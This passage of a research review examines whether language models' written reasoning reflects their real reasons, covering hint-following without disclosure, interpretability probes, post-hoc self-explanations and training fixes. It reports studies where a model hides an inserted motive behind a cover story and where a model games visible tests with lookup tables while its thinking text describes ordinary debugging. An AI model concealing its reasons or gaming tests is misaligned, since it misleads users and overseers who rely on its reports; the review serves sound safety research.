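Suppose a model gives the hinted answer to 30 of 60 questions and doesn't mention the hint in its reasoning for 18 of those 30. Without hints, it gives the answer the hint pointed to on 3 of the 60 questions. Then $\Delta = 18/60 - 3/60 = 0.25$.

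With simple hints, $\Delta$ was positive for all 11 models, ranging from +0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to +0.38 for GPT-5.5. On 60 questions, +0.38 is about 23 answers, but +0.03 is only about two, so the result for the lowest models could easily be chance. How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it left them out. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was in the middle of the range for leaving them out. GPT-5.5 left them out most often but followed them only moderately often.

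With complex hints, $\Delta$ fell to near zero for most models. It was +0.05 for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest value, +0.17, but it received a different kind of complex hint from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, and it almost always wrote out the computation. $\Delta$ fell little or not at all for gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron3-120B and OLMo3-32B, because they had seldom followed simple hints without saying so.

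Dhoot and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a model is unable to work out a complex hint or becomes less willing to follow a hint once it has to reason about it. The judge, another language model, also applied different criteria to the two kinds of hint. For a simple hint, it checked whether the reasoning referred to the supplied answer or relied on it. For a complex hint, it checked whether the reasoning carried out the computation. A model could therefore do the computation, argue for the same option on other grounds and still count as open about the hint. The fall in $\Delta$ is good evidence that traces of the hint appear in the text, but weaker evidence that the text discloses how the hint affected the answer.

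### Necessity and acknowledgement

Dhoot and colleagues tested which hints a model could work out without writing. They measured how often it worked out the option the hint pointed to, first with a chain of thought and then when answering at once. The necessity of the chain of thought is the first rate minus the second, so rates of 98% and 40% would give a necessity of 0.58. They used five kinds of hint at three levels of difficulty: small sums in which letters stood for numbers, products of large numbers, repeated rules like the one that starts with 3, elimination puzzles, and sums whose result gave a position in a second list.

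With a chain of thought, nearly every model could work out nearly every hint, so the differences in necessity came almost entirely from how well the models did without one. Most models could solve the elimination puzzles without a chain of thought, but gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B could not do so reliably. OLMo3-32B's accuracy fell from 83% on puzzles with one condition to 28% with two and 4% with three. Products of large numbers had high necessity for most models, but at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8 and between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned the last-two-digits shortcut, though nobody tested this. For most models, accuracy without a chain of thought depended much more on the kind of hint than on its difficulty.

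Necessity did not predict whether models acknowledged a hint. The rate at which they followed a hint without mentioning it was at most 0.30 for every combination of model and kind of hint. It stayed low even where necessity was low, meaning that the models could work out the hint without writing. They usually wrote out the solution to the puzzle anyway.

This is encouraging for anyone who reads chains of thought, but it weakens Emmons and colleagues' explanation. Most of these models could solve an elimination puzzle immediately, just as they could take in a letter in the metadata. Yet they often left the letter out of their reasoning and usually worked through the puzzle in writing, so necessity can't explain all of the difference. The models may write out the puzzle because it resembles problems they learned to solve in writing. Dhoot and colleagues also suspect a habit from training, and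 warn that a habit can disappear.

They also followed OLMo-3 through its training, using simple hints and 100 questions from a harder version of the MMLU exam. In the finished model, hints raised the rate of hinted answers by 19 percentage points when it had to answer at once and by 7 points when it could reason first. The chain of thought often led the model away from the hint, so it did more than defend the model's first inclination. At one earlier stage, after training on pairs of better and worse responses, reasoning did not reduce the effect of hints (11 points with reasoning and 9 without). In the transcripts from that stage, the model tended to rework its derivation until it reached the hinted answer, then presented the result as its own.

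The models in these experiments are no longer the newest. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A puzzle that one model has to work out in writing may be easy for its successor to solve in a single pass, so developers would have to measure again how necessary written reasoning is for each new model.

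### Reading the activity itself

When a model stops writing out its intermediate results, they may still be detectable in its internal activity. The Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic's interpretability team, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Such a tool might reveal the 70 and the 5 in the puzzle that starts with 3, even if the model wrote only "C".

The lens relies on averages over many positions in a text, some of which are noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activity into clusters and largely discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate values a model used in its reasoning. They present this as an early result.

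A concept that a tool can read is not always one that affects the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the concepts active in five small models when they answered at once with those active when they answered after a chain of thought. They extracted the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity down into separate features. Then they removed the concepts common to both cases and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

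$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{activity}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{activity without the shared concepts}).$$

Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability considerably, while removing the same number of other active concepts hardly changed it. But the amount of overlap only weakly predicted how far the probability fell. Cases with above-average overlap were only about 8% more likely than cases in general to show an above-average effect. Some of the shared concepts that mattered for the answer did not appear in the written reasoning.

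Wang and colleagues treat a large $\Delta p$ as a sign of faithfulness, which is questionable. They measured activity at the point where the model gives its answer, and only for questions on which it gave the same answer both times, so the shared concepts may include the answer itself. Removing a representation of "C" would make "C" less likely, however the model had arrived at it.

Jia and Mu had a similar problem. Their probes on Gemma-2 9B predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether the model would follow an error in its text. Yet shifting the model's activations along a single probe's direction never changed whether it followed the error. Shifting them along eight directions at once changed the behaviour in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error. The probes' accuracy also depended heavily on the labels. When Jia and Mu replaced crude keyword labels with a language model's judgements,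 the accuracy of a probe that distinguished the three kinds of behaviour fell from 99.9% to 75.0%. The probe had apparently learned to recognise which kind of error they had inserted.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from the long-term aim of fully explaining networks to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved practical enough that the company has built monitors on it and runs them on models in use. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

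## Can a model explain afterwards why it acted?

Users often ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. The chatbot produces its explanation after the answer, but the explanation can still be correct. To check it, researchers must know the real cause from another source. They have either traced the cause inside the network or planted it there themselves.

### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs, the method behind the cosine example, to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph contains two parallel paths. In one, which approximates the sum, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which finds the exact last digit, a memorised lookup for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give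 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They think this account differs from the actual computation because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed the circuits that do the adding without any such explanations to follow.

Barez and colleagues classify hidden shortcuts like this one as a failure of completeness and call the written account "lossy, not false". That seems too generous here. The remark about 6 and 9 roughly matches the lookup, but the graph has no carrying step, so if the graph is right, the account includes a step that did not happen.

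The graph could have missed such a step because it describes a simplified replacement for the network. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They have better evidence for the lookup, because the same feature is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960. When they replaced that feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

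### A reason planted in the thinking text

For *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 requests for lists, each with one item that models almost always include, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then planted a cause for leaving that item out by inserting a first-person statement into the model's thinking text, saying that it should omit the item and giving a reason. The reason was either plausible (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name) or extreme (Einstein was human and the model hated humans). The model continued the thinking text from there and wrote its list.

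For each request, three open-weight reasoning models produced 100 lists with no inserted reason, 100 with the extreme reason and 100 with the plausible one, for a total of 45,000. In a second experiment, Hao and colleagues asked the models why they had not mentioned the item. The researchers counted a reply as disclosure if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision.

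| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the item, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the item, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Replies disclosing the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Replies disclosing the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text changed the lists, but it contained an instruction as well as a reason. The first experiment therefore shows that models tend to carry out a decision written in their thinking text, but it doesn't show that they follow an argument there. DeepSeek-R1 complied more often when the reason was hateful than when it was plausible, possibly because the hateful version repeated the ban in capital letters.

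The replies often gave other reasons, for example that the list favoured a variety of fields. Disclosure also varied greatly between requests. Qwen3-235B's disclosure rate for plausible reasons ranged from 16% on one request to 99% on another.

### What the low disclosure rates measure

Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when the model had left the item out, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 lists with an inserted reason. If the second description is right, the model often had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 included the item in 43.6% of its lists despite the plausible reason, so counting only the other 56.4% could raise its disclosure rate from 35.3% to as much as 63% (35.3 / 56.4). For the extreme reason, the same correction raises the rate only from 5.1% to 6.9%, so that result holds under either description.

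Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion for disclosure was strict. A reply that mentioned "some concerns" about the item could count as evasive, and the disclosure rate doesn't separate evasive replies from false ones. Qwen3-8B's disclosure rate of 1.0% therefore doesn't mean that it invented a reason 99% of the time. The sorting seems reliable, since the language model that judged the replies agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

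It also matters whether the model could still read its earlier thinking when it answered the follow-up question. Some chat programs delete old thinking text before the next turn, and a model without that text could only guess at the inserted reason. In the two full transcripts that Hao and colleagues print, both from DeepSeek-R1, the earlier thinking was apparently still available. In one, the model writes in its new thinking text that it left Einstein out because of resentment towards humanity, adds "I can't reveal that irrational bias", and plans a cover story about the dates of his work. Qwen3-235B's 70.9% also suggests that the text was available, because a model could hardly guess the point about pseudo-scientific groups so often.

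In the second transcript's thinking text, the model calls the omission "intentionally provocative" and looks for ways to justify it, without mentioning a hidden motive. Someone who read the thinking text would detect the concealment in the first transcript but could miss it in the second.

Both conversations began with an instruction that the thinking section was private and that the user could not see it without the model's permission. A model might reasonably take this as a reason not to quote from the section. If the same instruction preceded all the conversations, the disclosure rates partly measure how models treat text they have been told is private.

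The models were asked why a particular list lacked Einstein, and the inserted text was the reason, even though they did not write it. One could object that they were right to disown it, since a statement of hatred for humans is probably a poor description of what usually drives DeepSeek-R1. This objection is stronger against generalising from the extreme reasons to reasons that models write for themselves. The plausible reasons are more like self-written ones, and all three models disclosed them more often than the extreme reasons.

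Hao and colleagues also took a hateful instruction to omit Abraham Lincoln, which they had inserted into the thinking text, and put it in the user's message instead. DeepSeek-R1 then openly explained that it had left Lincoln out because the user had told it to. When the instruction was in the thinking text, the model called the omission "my own decision" in its thinking but gave the user a different reason. The phrase "my own decision" came from the inserted text, so it is weak evidence that the model had adopted the motive as its own.

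Hao and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity during false explanations to directions associated with certain traits. The highest correlations were 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for "evil" and 0.41 for dishonesty. They conclude that the false explanations follow a systematic pattern. But these correlations are maxima over 50 items, and without the same figures for honest explanations, they aren't evidence that the activity indicates dishonesty. A polite, truthful reply to a puzzled user might also score high on sycophancy.

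### A cause that left no text

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered the internal activity of six open-weight reasoning models as they read a request for a haiku, without changing the text. The models then treated the request as one for a haiku on a different topic. For example, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone wrote one about a quark. When Ou had the models quote their request, they gave the wrong topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models whose poems Ou could score, 99% of the poems were about the wrong topic.

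Warnings hardly helped. Even when the prompt repeated the true topic, fewer than 5% of the poems returned to only that topic. After a warning, one small model explained the conflict in about 29% of its chains of thought by inventing a mistake or change of mind by the user. In the rest, it simply asserted the wrong topic. The 29% is approximate because it can be hard to tell an invented event from a misreading of the warning.

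These explanations may have accurately reflected the model's internal state. Ou considers the possibility that the alteration changed how the network represented its input, so that the model wrote about a quark because it had, in effect, read "quark". However, Ou favours the view that the model held a false belief, because it overrode a clear warning that the alteration had left intact. Either way, a user who relied on the model's account would be misled about what they had asked for.

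Ou also tried to trigger a self-check inside one model, but it never restored the true topic in 24 attempts. Ou argues that a self-check must use the same internal state that was altered, and recommends external checks instead. A person or program with the original request could immediately detect that the poem was about something else. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and no special training in reporting their internal states, so Ou leaves open whether the strongest commercial models would detect the change.

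### People who misreport their reasons

People also give confident but wrong accounts of their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

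Nisbett and Wilson also retell a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most then soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum, but fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one, yet they all credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

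Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging which causes would plausibly produce it, not by looking up what happened in their minds. They are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. The best evidence comes from a study in which women read a job applicant's file and then reported how particular facts, such as her grades or a spilled cup of coffee, had affected their opinion of her. Outsiders who had not seen the file guessed what the effects would be. For judgements of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, their reports correlated at −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly.

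This suggests that a useful way to test a model's explanation is to check whether it contains anything an outsider could not have guessed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 fails this test, because anyone who had learned arithmetic at school could have written it without seeing inside the network.

The human studies have their own weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also say their studies don't show that people could never report such processes accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects that the stocking study asked about the causes of a decision, while introspection should be judged on the process of deciding. That may be right about introspection, but someone checking a model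 for bias usually needs to know the causes.

The resemblance between people and models is also limited to behaviour. The shoppers presumably had no record of the position effect, whereas DeepSeek-R1 apparently had the inserted reason in its context when it gave Einstein's dates as the explanation. In its first transcript, the model resembles a person who knows the reason and gives a different one.

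### Self-reports that beat an outsider's guess

Models can sometimes report influences that common sense would not reveal. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences by fine-tuning them, that is, by training them further on examples. The examples showed the choices of 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights $w_i$ between −100 and 100 and chose the option with the higher score

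$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$. The weights themselves never appeared in the training examples.

Plunkett and colleagues used 50 new choices for each character to work out how heavily the fine-tuned models actually weighted each attribute. They asked the models to report these weights in separate conversations, so that the models could not look back at their choices. The reported weights correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, reports from the original models, which had not seen the examples, correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

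A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.75 means that they account for about 56%. The models also reported stable preferences instead of making a decision, and such reports are easier to prepare for than explanations of a particular past act. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, and fine-tuning may have taught the models a description of the preferences along with the preferences themselves. The researchers checked the reports against weights they estimated statistically from the models' choices, so anyone with enough recorded choices does not need the self-report.

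### What an execution log records

An executor can record its work as it acts, without relying on a later explanation. Suppose Shakey's executor, PLANEX, logged the name of each action before taking it, along with the kernel it had found to be true. If someone asked why the robot skipped "push box to door" after reopening the door, the log would show that the kernel for the final push, which includes "box next to door", already held.

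A log written by the program that executes a plan would be reliable because the program would record the same facts it had just used to choose the action. A model's self-report is new text about an earlier computation, and nothing ensures that the two agree. Programmers can still make mistakes in the logging code, and the log, like the plan, would repeat any sensor error and leave out the planner's reasons.

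The program that runs a language-model agent can reliably log the agent's tool calls. If the agent claims to have tested some code but the log contains no call that ran a test, the log shows that the claim is false. But the log does not record why the model generated one call and not another.

Saving the thinking text as well would have shown the inserted reason for omitting Einstein, whatever the model told the user. In Ou's experiment, the saved text would contain the original request and a poem about something else, but not the alteration that caused the mismatch. For 36 + 59, it would contain the question and the answer, but not how the network added the numbers.

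## Can training make the written reasoning determine the answer?

An executor depends on its plan because it has no other way to determine which action to take. A language model can always answer from the question without using its chain of thought, so researchers have tried to train or prompt models to rely on the written reasoning. The usual training of reasoning models does not require this.

### Why a reward for correct answers is not enough

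In the usual method, a model writes several responses to each problem, and a program rewards the ones with a correct final answer. Training then makes every token in the better responses more likely, whether or not the model used that token to reach the answer. For a prompt $P$, a chain of thought $C$, an answer $A$ and a reward $R(A)$, the model's expected reward is

$$\sum_{C}\sum_{A} p(C \mid P)\,p(A \mid P,C)\,R(A) = \sum_{A} p(A \mid P)\,R(A).$$

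When training rewards only the final answer, two models that are equally likely to give any particular answer earn the same reward on average, even if one calculates its answer from its chain of thought and the other ignores it. The reward favours useful text only indirectly, when the model can't find the correct answer without writing.

Jia and colleagues built two tasks in which a model could earn reward by taking a shortcut. In the first, a 1-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. During ordinary training the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, and its accuracy levelled off near 75%, but its reasoning seldom contained the guess. In the second, a 4-billion-parameter model had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It learned to write a lookup table that returned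 the expected output for each visible test. It passed nearly all of those tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Its thinking text described ordinary debugging and almost never included the table.

### Where the 10-to-14-point drop comes from

Basu and Chakraborty cite a drop in faithfulness of 10 to 14 points from training with this kind of reward. The figures come from Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, who put a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's thinking text and let the model continue. They count the model as faithful on an item if it meets three conditions:

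- Its normal response supports the same answer throughout, or explains any change of position.
- Its response after the insertion does so too.
- The insertion changes either the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer.

Twelve open-weight models failed on 49.7% of items, drawn from seven tasks such as mathematics, programming and legal decisions. To isolate the effect of training, Han and colleagues compared differently trained versions of two models with about 7 billion parameters: MiMo-7B, two versions of which were among the twelve, and Olmo-3-7B. These are the shares of items on which each version was faithful:

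| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Base model trained to imitate written solutions | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| The same, then rewarded for correct answers | 46.32% | 50.93% |
| Base model rewarded for correct answers, without imitation | 58.74% | not tested |

The reward lowered the score by almost 14 points in one family and a little over 10 in the other. But it made almost no difference when applied directly to MiMo's base model, so the drop has been shown only for two models and one order of training.

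The third condition also makes the drop harder to interpret. A model that notices the planted flaw, points it out and returns to its original answer fails the test, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Training that made a model better at catching errors would therefore lower its score. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since most failures across the twelve models came from inconsistent text after the insertion. In a "silent correction", for example, the model follows the flawed argument, then gives the right answer without saying what was wrong. A reward for correctness is the same for a silent correction as for an explained one.

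Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the strongest predictor of faithfulness in their sample, which seems to contradict the figure they cite. However, their test removes a reasoning step, while RFEval inserts a bad argument. The models they compare also differ in many other ways, and the DeepSeek models they class as products of reinforcement learning are distilled versions, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model, which is better evidence of what the training does.

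### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first remedies, which changed the prompts without training the model. The model splits a question into simpler ones. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, it asks when each band formed. A program then puts each subquestion to the model in a new conversation, without the original question. If the user has suggested an answer, it can't affect the subanswers unless the model has copied it into a subquestion. Finally, the model receives the original question with all the subanswers and chooses an option.

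Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with subquestions asked and answered in a single context. They used one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 300 questions from each of four sets:

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an error in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
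| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The question-and-answer format alone made answers respond to errors, but with a single context the user swayed the model even more than before. Only separate contexts reduced that influence. They also lowered accuracy by about 4 points, partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question.

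The separation ends at the last step, where the model receives the question again and can disregard subanswers that do not support the option it is biased toward.

### Blocking the shortcut during training

Jia and colleagues leave the reward as it is and change how the model learns from it. They tried four changes:

- The update mask prevents the answer's tokens from reading the prompt while the training program calculates the update.
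- The gradient mask lets the answer read the prompt, but stops the update from strengthening that connection.
- The chain-of-thought gradient lets only the positions in the reasoning text contribute directly to changes in the network's parameters.
- Adversarial training disturbs the network's representation of the prompt in the most damaging direction, so that the answer has to rely on something else.

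In the arithmetic task, all four methods made the professor's guess appear in the reasoning far more often. The chain-of-thought gradient also improved accuracy on problems with wrong guesses. In the programming task, none stopped the model from writing lookup tables, but all except the gradient mask made the table appear much more often in the thinking text. Results were similar for a model with 12 billion parameters.

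These counts are generous because they include any text that contains the guessed number, and a model that adopts a wrong guess is likely to write that number as its own result. In the programming example that Jia and colleagues print, the thinking texts of the three successful methods list ordinary bugs, include the phrase "a corrected version" and then give the lookup table, which a reader could also have found in the final answer. None of them contains an explicit statement that the program cheats.

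Their test of transfer is more persuasive. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems without hints, using either ordinary training or the chain-of-thought gradient, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. Both versions followed the hints about equally often and were equally accurate without them. As ordinary training went on, explicit acknowledgements of the hints the model followed became rarer in its text. With the chain-of-thought gradient, the rate of acknowledgement held steady, and the hint's value appeared in about 90% of the texts. The gain in openness therefore extended to a kind of manipulation absent from training, though the test was still limited to mathematics.

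All four changes apply only during training. Afterwards the model reads the whole prompt as before, so its reliance on the written reasoning is a learned tendency.

### Hiding the question from the answer

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also restricts the model while it is in use. It first trains the model on four kinds of example. The first is an ordinary question with a chain of thought and a correct answer. The second pairs the same question with an argument for a different answer, which the model has to give. The third adds a misleading cue to the question, such as an MIT professor's wrong opinion, but keeps the original reasoning and answer. The fourth removes the question. In the last three, the model learns only to produce the answer from the given text, so it does not learn to write bad arguments.

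When the trained model has finished its reasoning, an attention mask then prevents the answer's tokens from reading the question. The answer options stay visible. Wang and colleagues combine four tests into one score:

$$G = \sqrt[4]{F \times E \times I \times (1 - D)}.$$

Here $F$ is the share of answers that change when dots replace the reasoning, $E$ is the early-answering score that Lanham and colleagues introduced, $I$ is the share that change when an argument for another answer replaces the reasoning, and $D$ is the share that change when the question changes and the reasoning stays the same. Over twelve combinations of three models and four question sets, CASE scored on average 37% higher than the best rival method in each, with about the same accuracy. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Easy, the school science questions:

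| | Accuracy | $F$ | $D$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% | 0.627 |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 0.646 |
| Trained on StrategyQA instead, with mask | 91.2% | 64.4% | 2.2% | 0.614 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the mask. Much of it is automatic because, when the mask hides the question and dots replace the reasoning, the model has little except the options to answer from, so many answers are bound to change.

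The last row of the table tests transfer, since StrategyQA consists of true-or-false questions on general knowledge. Wang and colleagues report that CASE's faithfulness carries over to new question sets, where it averaged 0.650 against 0.366 for the original models. But the mask works on any question set, and on StrategyQA CASE scores slightly below the mask without any training, so this result gives no evidence that the effect of the training itself carried over.

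The mask also lets the question affect the answer without going through the written reasoning. The model computes its internal activity at each word of the reasoning while the question is visible, and it can still use that activity when it answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that information about the question can pass through this activity, and their results suggest that a lot does. On StrategyQA, when they masked the entire question, changing it while keeping every word of the reasoning still changed 65% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. Random guessing between true and false would change at most half. The new question probably altered the activity at the reasoning words, which then changed the answer.

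The obvious fix is to delete the question and have the model process its reasoning afresh. Wang and colleagues tried this with the trained model on ARC Easy. Accuracy hardly changed, but replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 37.4% of answers, compared with 63.6% under the mask. They conclude that the mask is better because it preserves the activity the model computed with the question present. But that activity is a problem if the goal is for the words themselves to contain the reasons for the answer.

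### Reasoning that merely states the answer

Wang and colleagues warn that if developers trained a model from the start so that its answer could depend only on the words of its reasoning, the reasoning might "simply reveal the answer". The training examples specify the correct answer, but many chains of thought can lead to it, and the easiest text from which to read off C is "The answer is C". In that case, the network would compute the answer before writing any of the reasoning.

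Such a text would fully satisfy their definition of faithfulness, since it determines the answer, nothing in the question adds to it, and changing it to "The answer is B" changes the result. But a reader could not learn from it why the model chose C. Wang and colleagues give this problem, which they do not test, as a reason for keeping the question available while the model learns and supplying full worked arguments from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as examples. The lookup tables in Jia and colleagues' thinking texts look like a mild case of the same problem, because there too a draft of the answer had moved into the reasoning.

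### Rewarding dependence on each step

Basu and Chakraborty propose a reward for the property they measured. During training, a program drops one step from the model's reasoning at random. The model earns a reward if its answer changes and a penalty if it doesn't. A second version of the method adds a lower limit on

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P, C_{-i})\bigr)\right],$$

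where $C_{-i}$ is the reasoning without step $i$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If dropping a step makes no difference to the answer, $V$ is zero.

They tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 200 school mathematics problems. The average reward was −0.129 with the limit and −0.343 with a reward for correctness alone. They did not test other tasks or measure afterwards whether the model depended more on its steps.

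The limit they set gives no protection, because $V$ can never be negative and they required only that it stay above −0.05. During training, $V$ was about 0.0000035, so by their own measure, dropping a step had almost no effect on the answer. The reward also has a weakness, because a model could earn it by becoming erratic whenever a step is missing.

### Rewarding text that predicts behaviour

A reader who wants to predict a model's behavior may care less whether its written reasoning produced the answer than whether it states the rule the model follows. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts (2026) designed counterfactual simulation training for this purpose. As Basu and Chakraborty describe it, a second model, with 235 billion parameters, reads the chain of thought and predicts what the first model would do if the input were different. The first model earns a reward when its text leads to correct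 predictions. In the earlier example of the river and the salt flat, the second model would have applied the stated rule about hemispheres to the reversed question and usually mispredicted Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer, so the text would have earned little reward.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a whole family of such objectives. Ordinary training scores each response by itself, so it can't detect a conflict between two responses that both look reasonable. They would add a function $\phi$ that scores related responses together, for instance 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not:

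$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right],$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the model's responses to the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. One of the responses can be the model's description of its own behaviour. If a model says that it rejects every loan applicant below a certain income, $\phi$ would penalise it for approving one. Training could then correct the description or the decisions. This matters to an auditor, because the first makes the model more honest about a bad rule and the second makes it follow a rule it may only have professed.

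Pres and colleagues present this as a research programme. The best evidence that such training can generalise comes from Plunkett and colleagues, whose models learned to report their preferences more accurately even for characters left out of that training. Consistency can also do harm. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which it increased a model's tendency to agree with users. Consistency also doesn't make the answer depend on the written reasoning. A model could decide first and then write a rule that correctly describes all its decisions, even though the rule is a post-hoc rationale.

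### Asking for better reasoning

Written reasoning can look more honest or more thorough without having more influence on the answer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) make this argument under the name "causal bypass" in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*. They mention penalising unfaithful reasoning in their abstract, but their experiments involve no penalty and no training. They compare an ordinary prompt with one that tells the model an auditor is reading and asks it to set out any thoughts about evaluation or manipulation. A program that searches for signs of manipulation scored the text from the second prompt 5.1 points higher on a 100-point risk scale, which is unsurprising because that prompt asked for such remarks.

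In a separate experiment, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues measured how much reasoning influenced answers. They wrote eight short problems with reasoning, such as (23 + 17) × 3, and gave them to a model with 0.5 billion parameters. They then replaced the network's activity at the words of the reasoning with activity from a prompt that lacked it. On four of the eight problems, this lowered the probability of the given answer no more than replacing activity elsewhere did. The experiments are consistent with their conclusion but do not establish it. By their figures, the model gave every one of those answers a probability below 1 in 200,000 before any replacement, so the test provides little evidence about how it produces its own answers. They also never measured the influence of reasoning under the prompt about the auditor.

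Basu and Chakraborty ran a more direct test on DeepSeek-V3.2, asking it to explain why each step in its reasoning about a film review was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3. Removing a step changed the answer 15.4% of the time, only slightly more than the 14.1% under the ordinary prompt. When they instead asked for the indicators of sentiment one by one, the rate rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

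### How these methods compare with an executor

Someone can read an executor's code to verify that it has no other route from the goal to the action. Of the methods above, only separate contexts and the attention mask restrict what a model can draw on while it is in use, and both leave gaps. With separate contexts, the final step still sees the original question. With the mask, the model's internal activity at the written words can carry information that the words do not. The training methods change how likely a model is to use or disclose something, and researchers have to retest this effect for each new model and task.

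Even if training made the answer depend only on the written reasoning, a reader still wouldn't know why the model wrote that reasoning. The chain of thought would be like a plan that an executor follows, and the network that wrote it would be like the planner, whose reasons remain hidden. How useful this is to a reader depends on how much of the work of reaching the answer is in the text. Shakey's five-step plan is informative because each step has its own effect on the world, and a person can check whether the next step is possible. A plan that consists only of "choose C" is just as binding on its executor but gives a reader nothing to check.

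## Do agents carry out the plans they announce?

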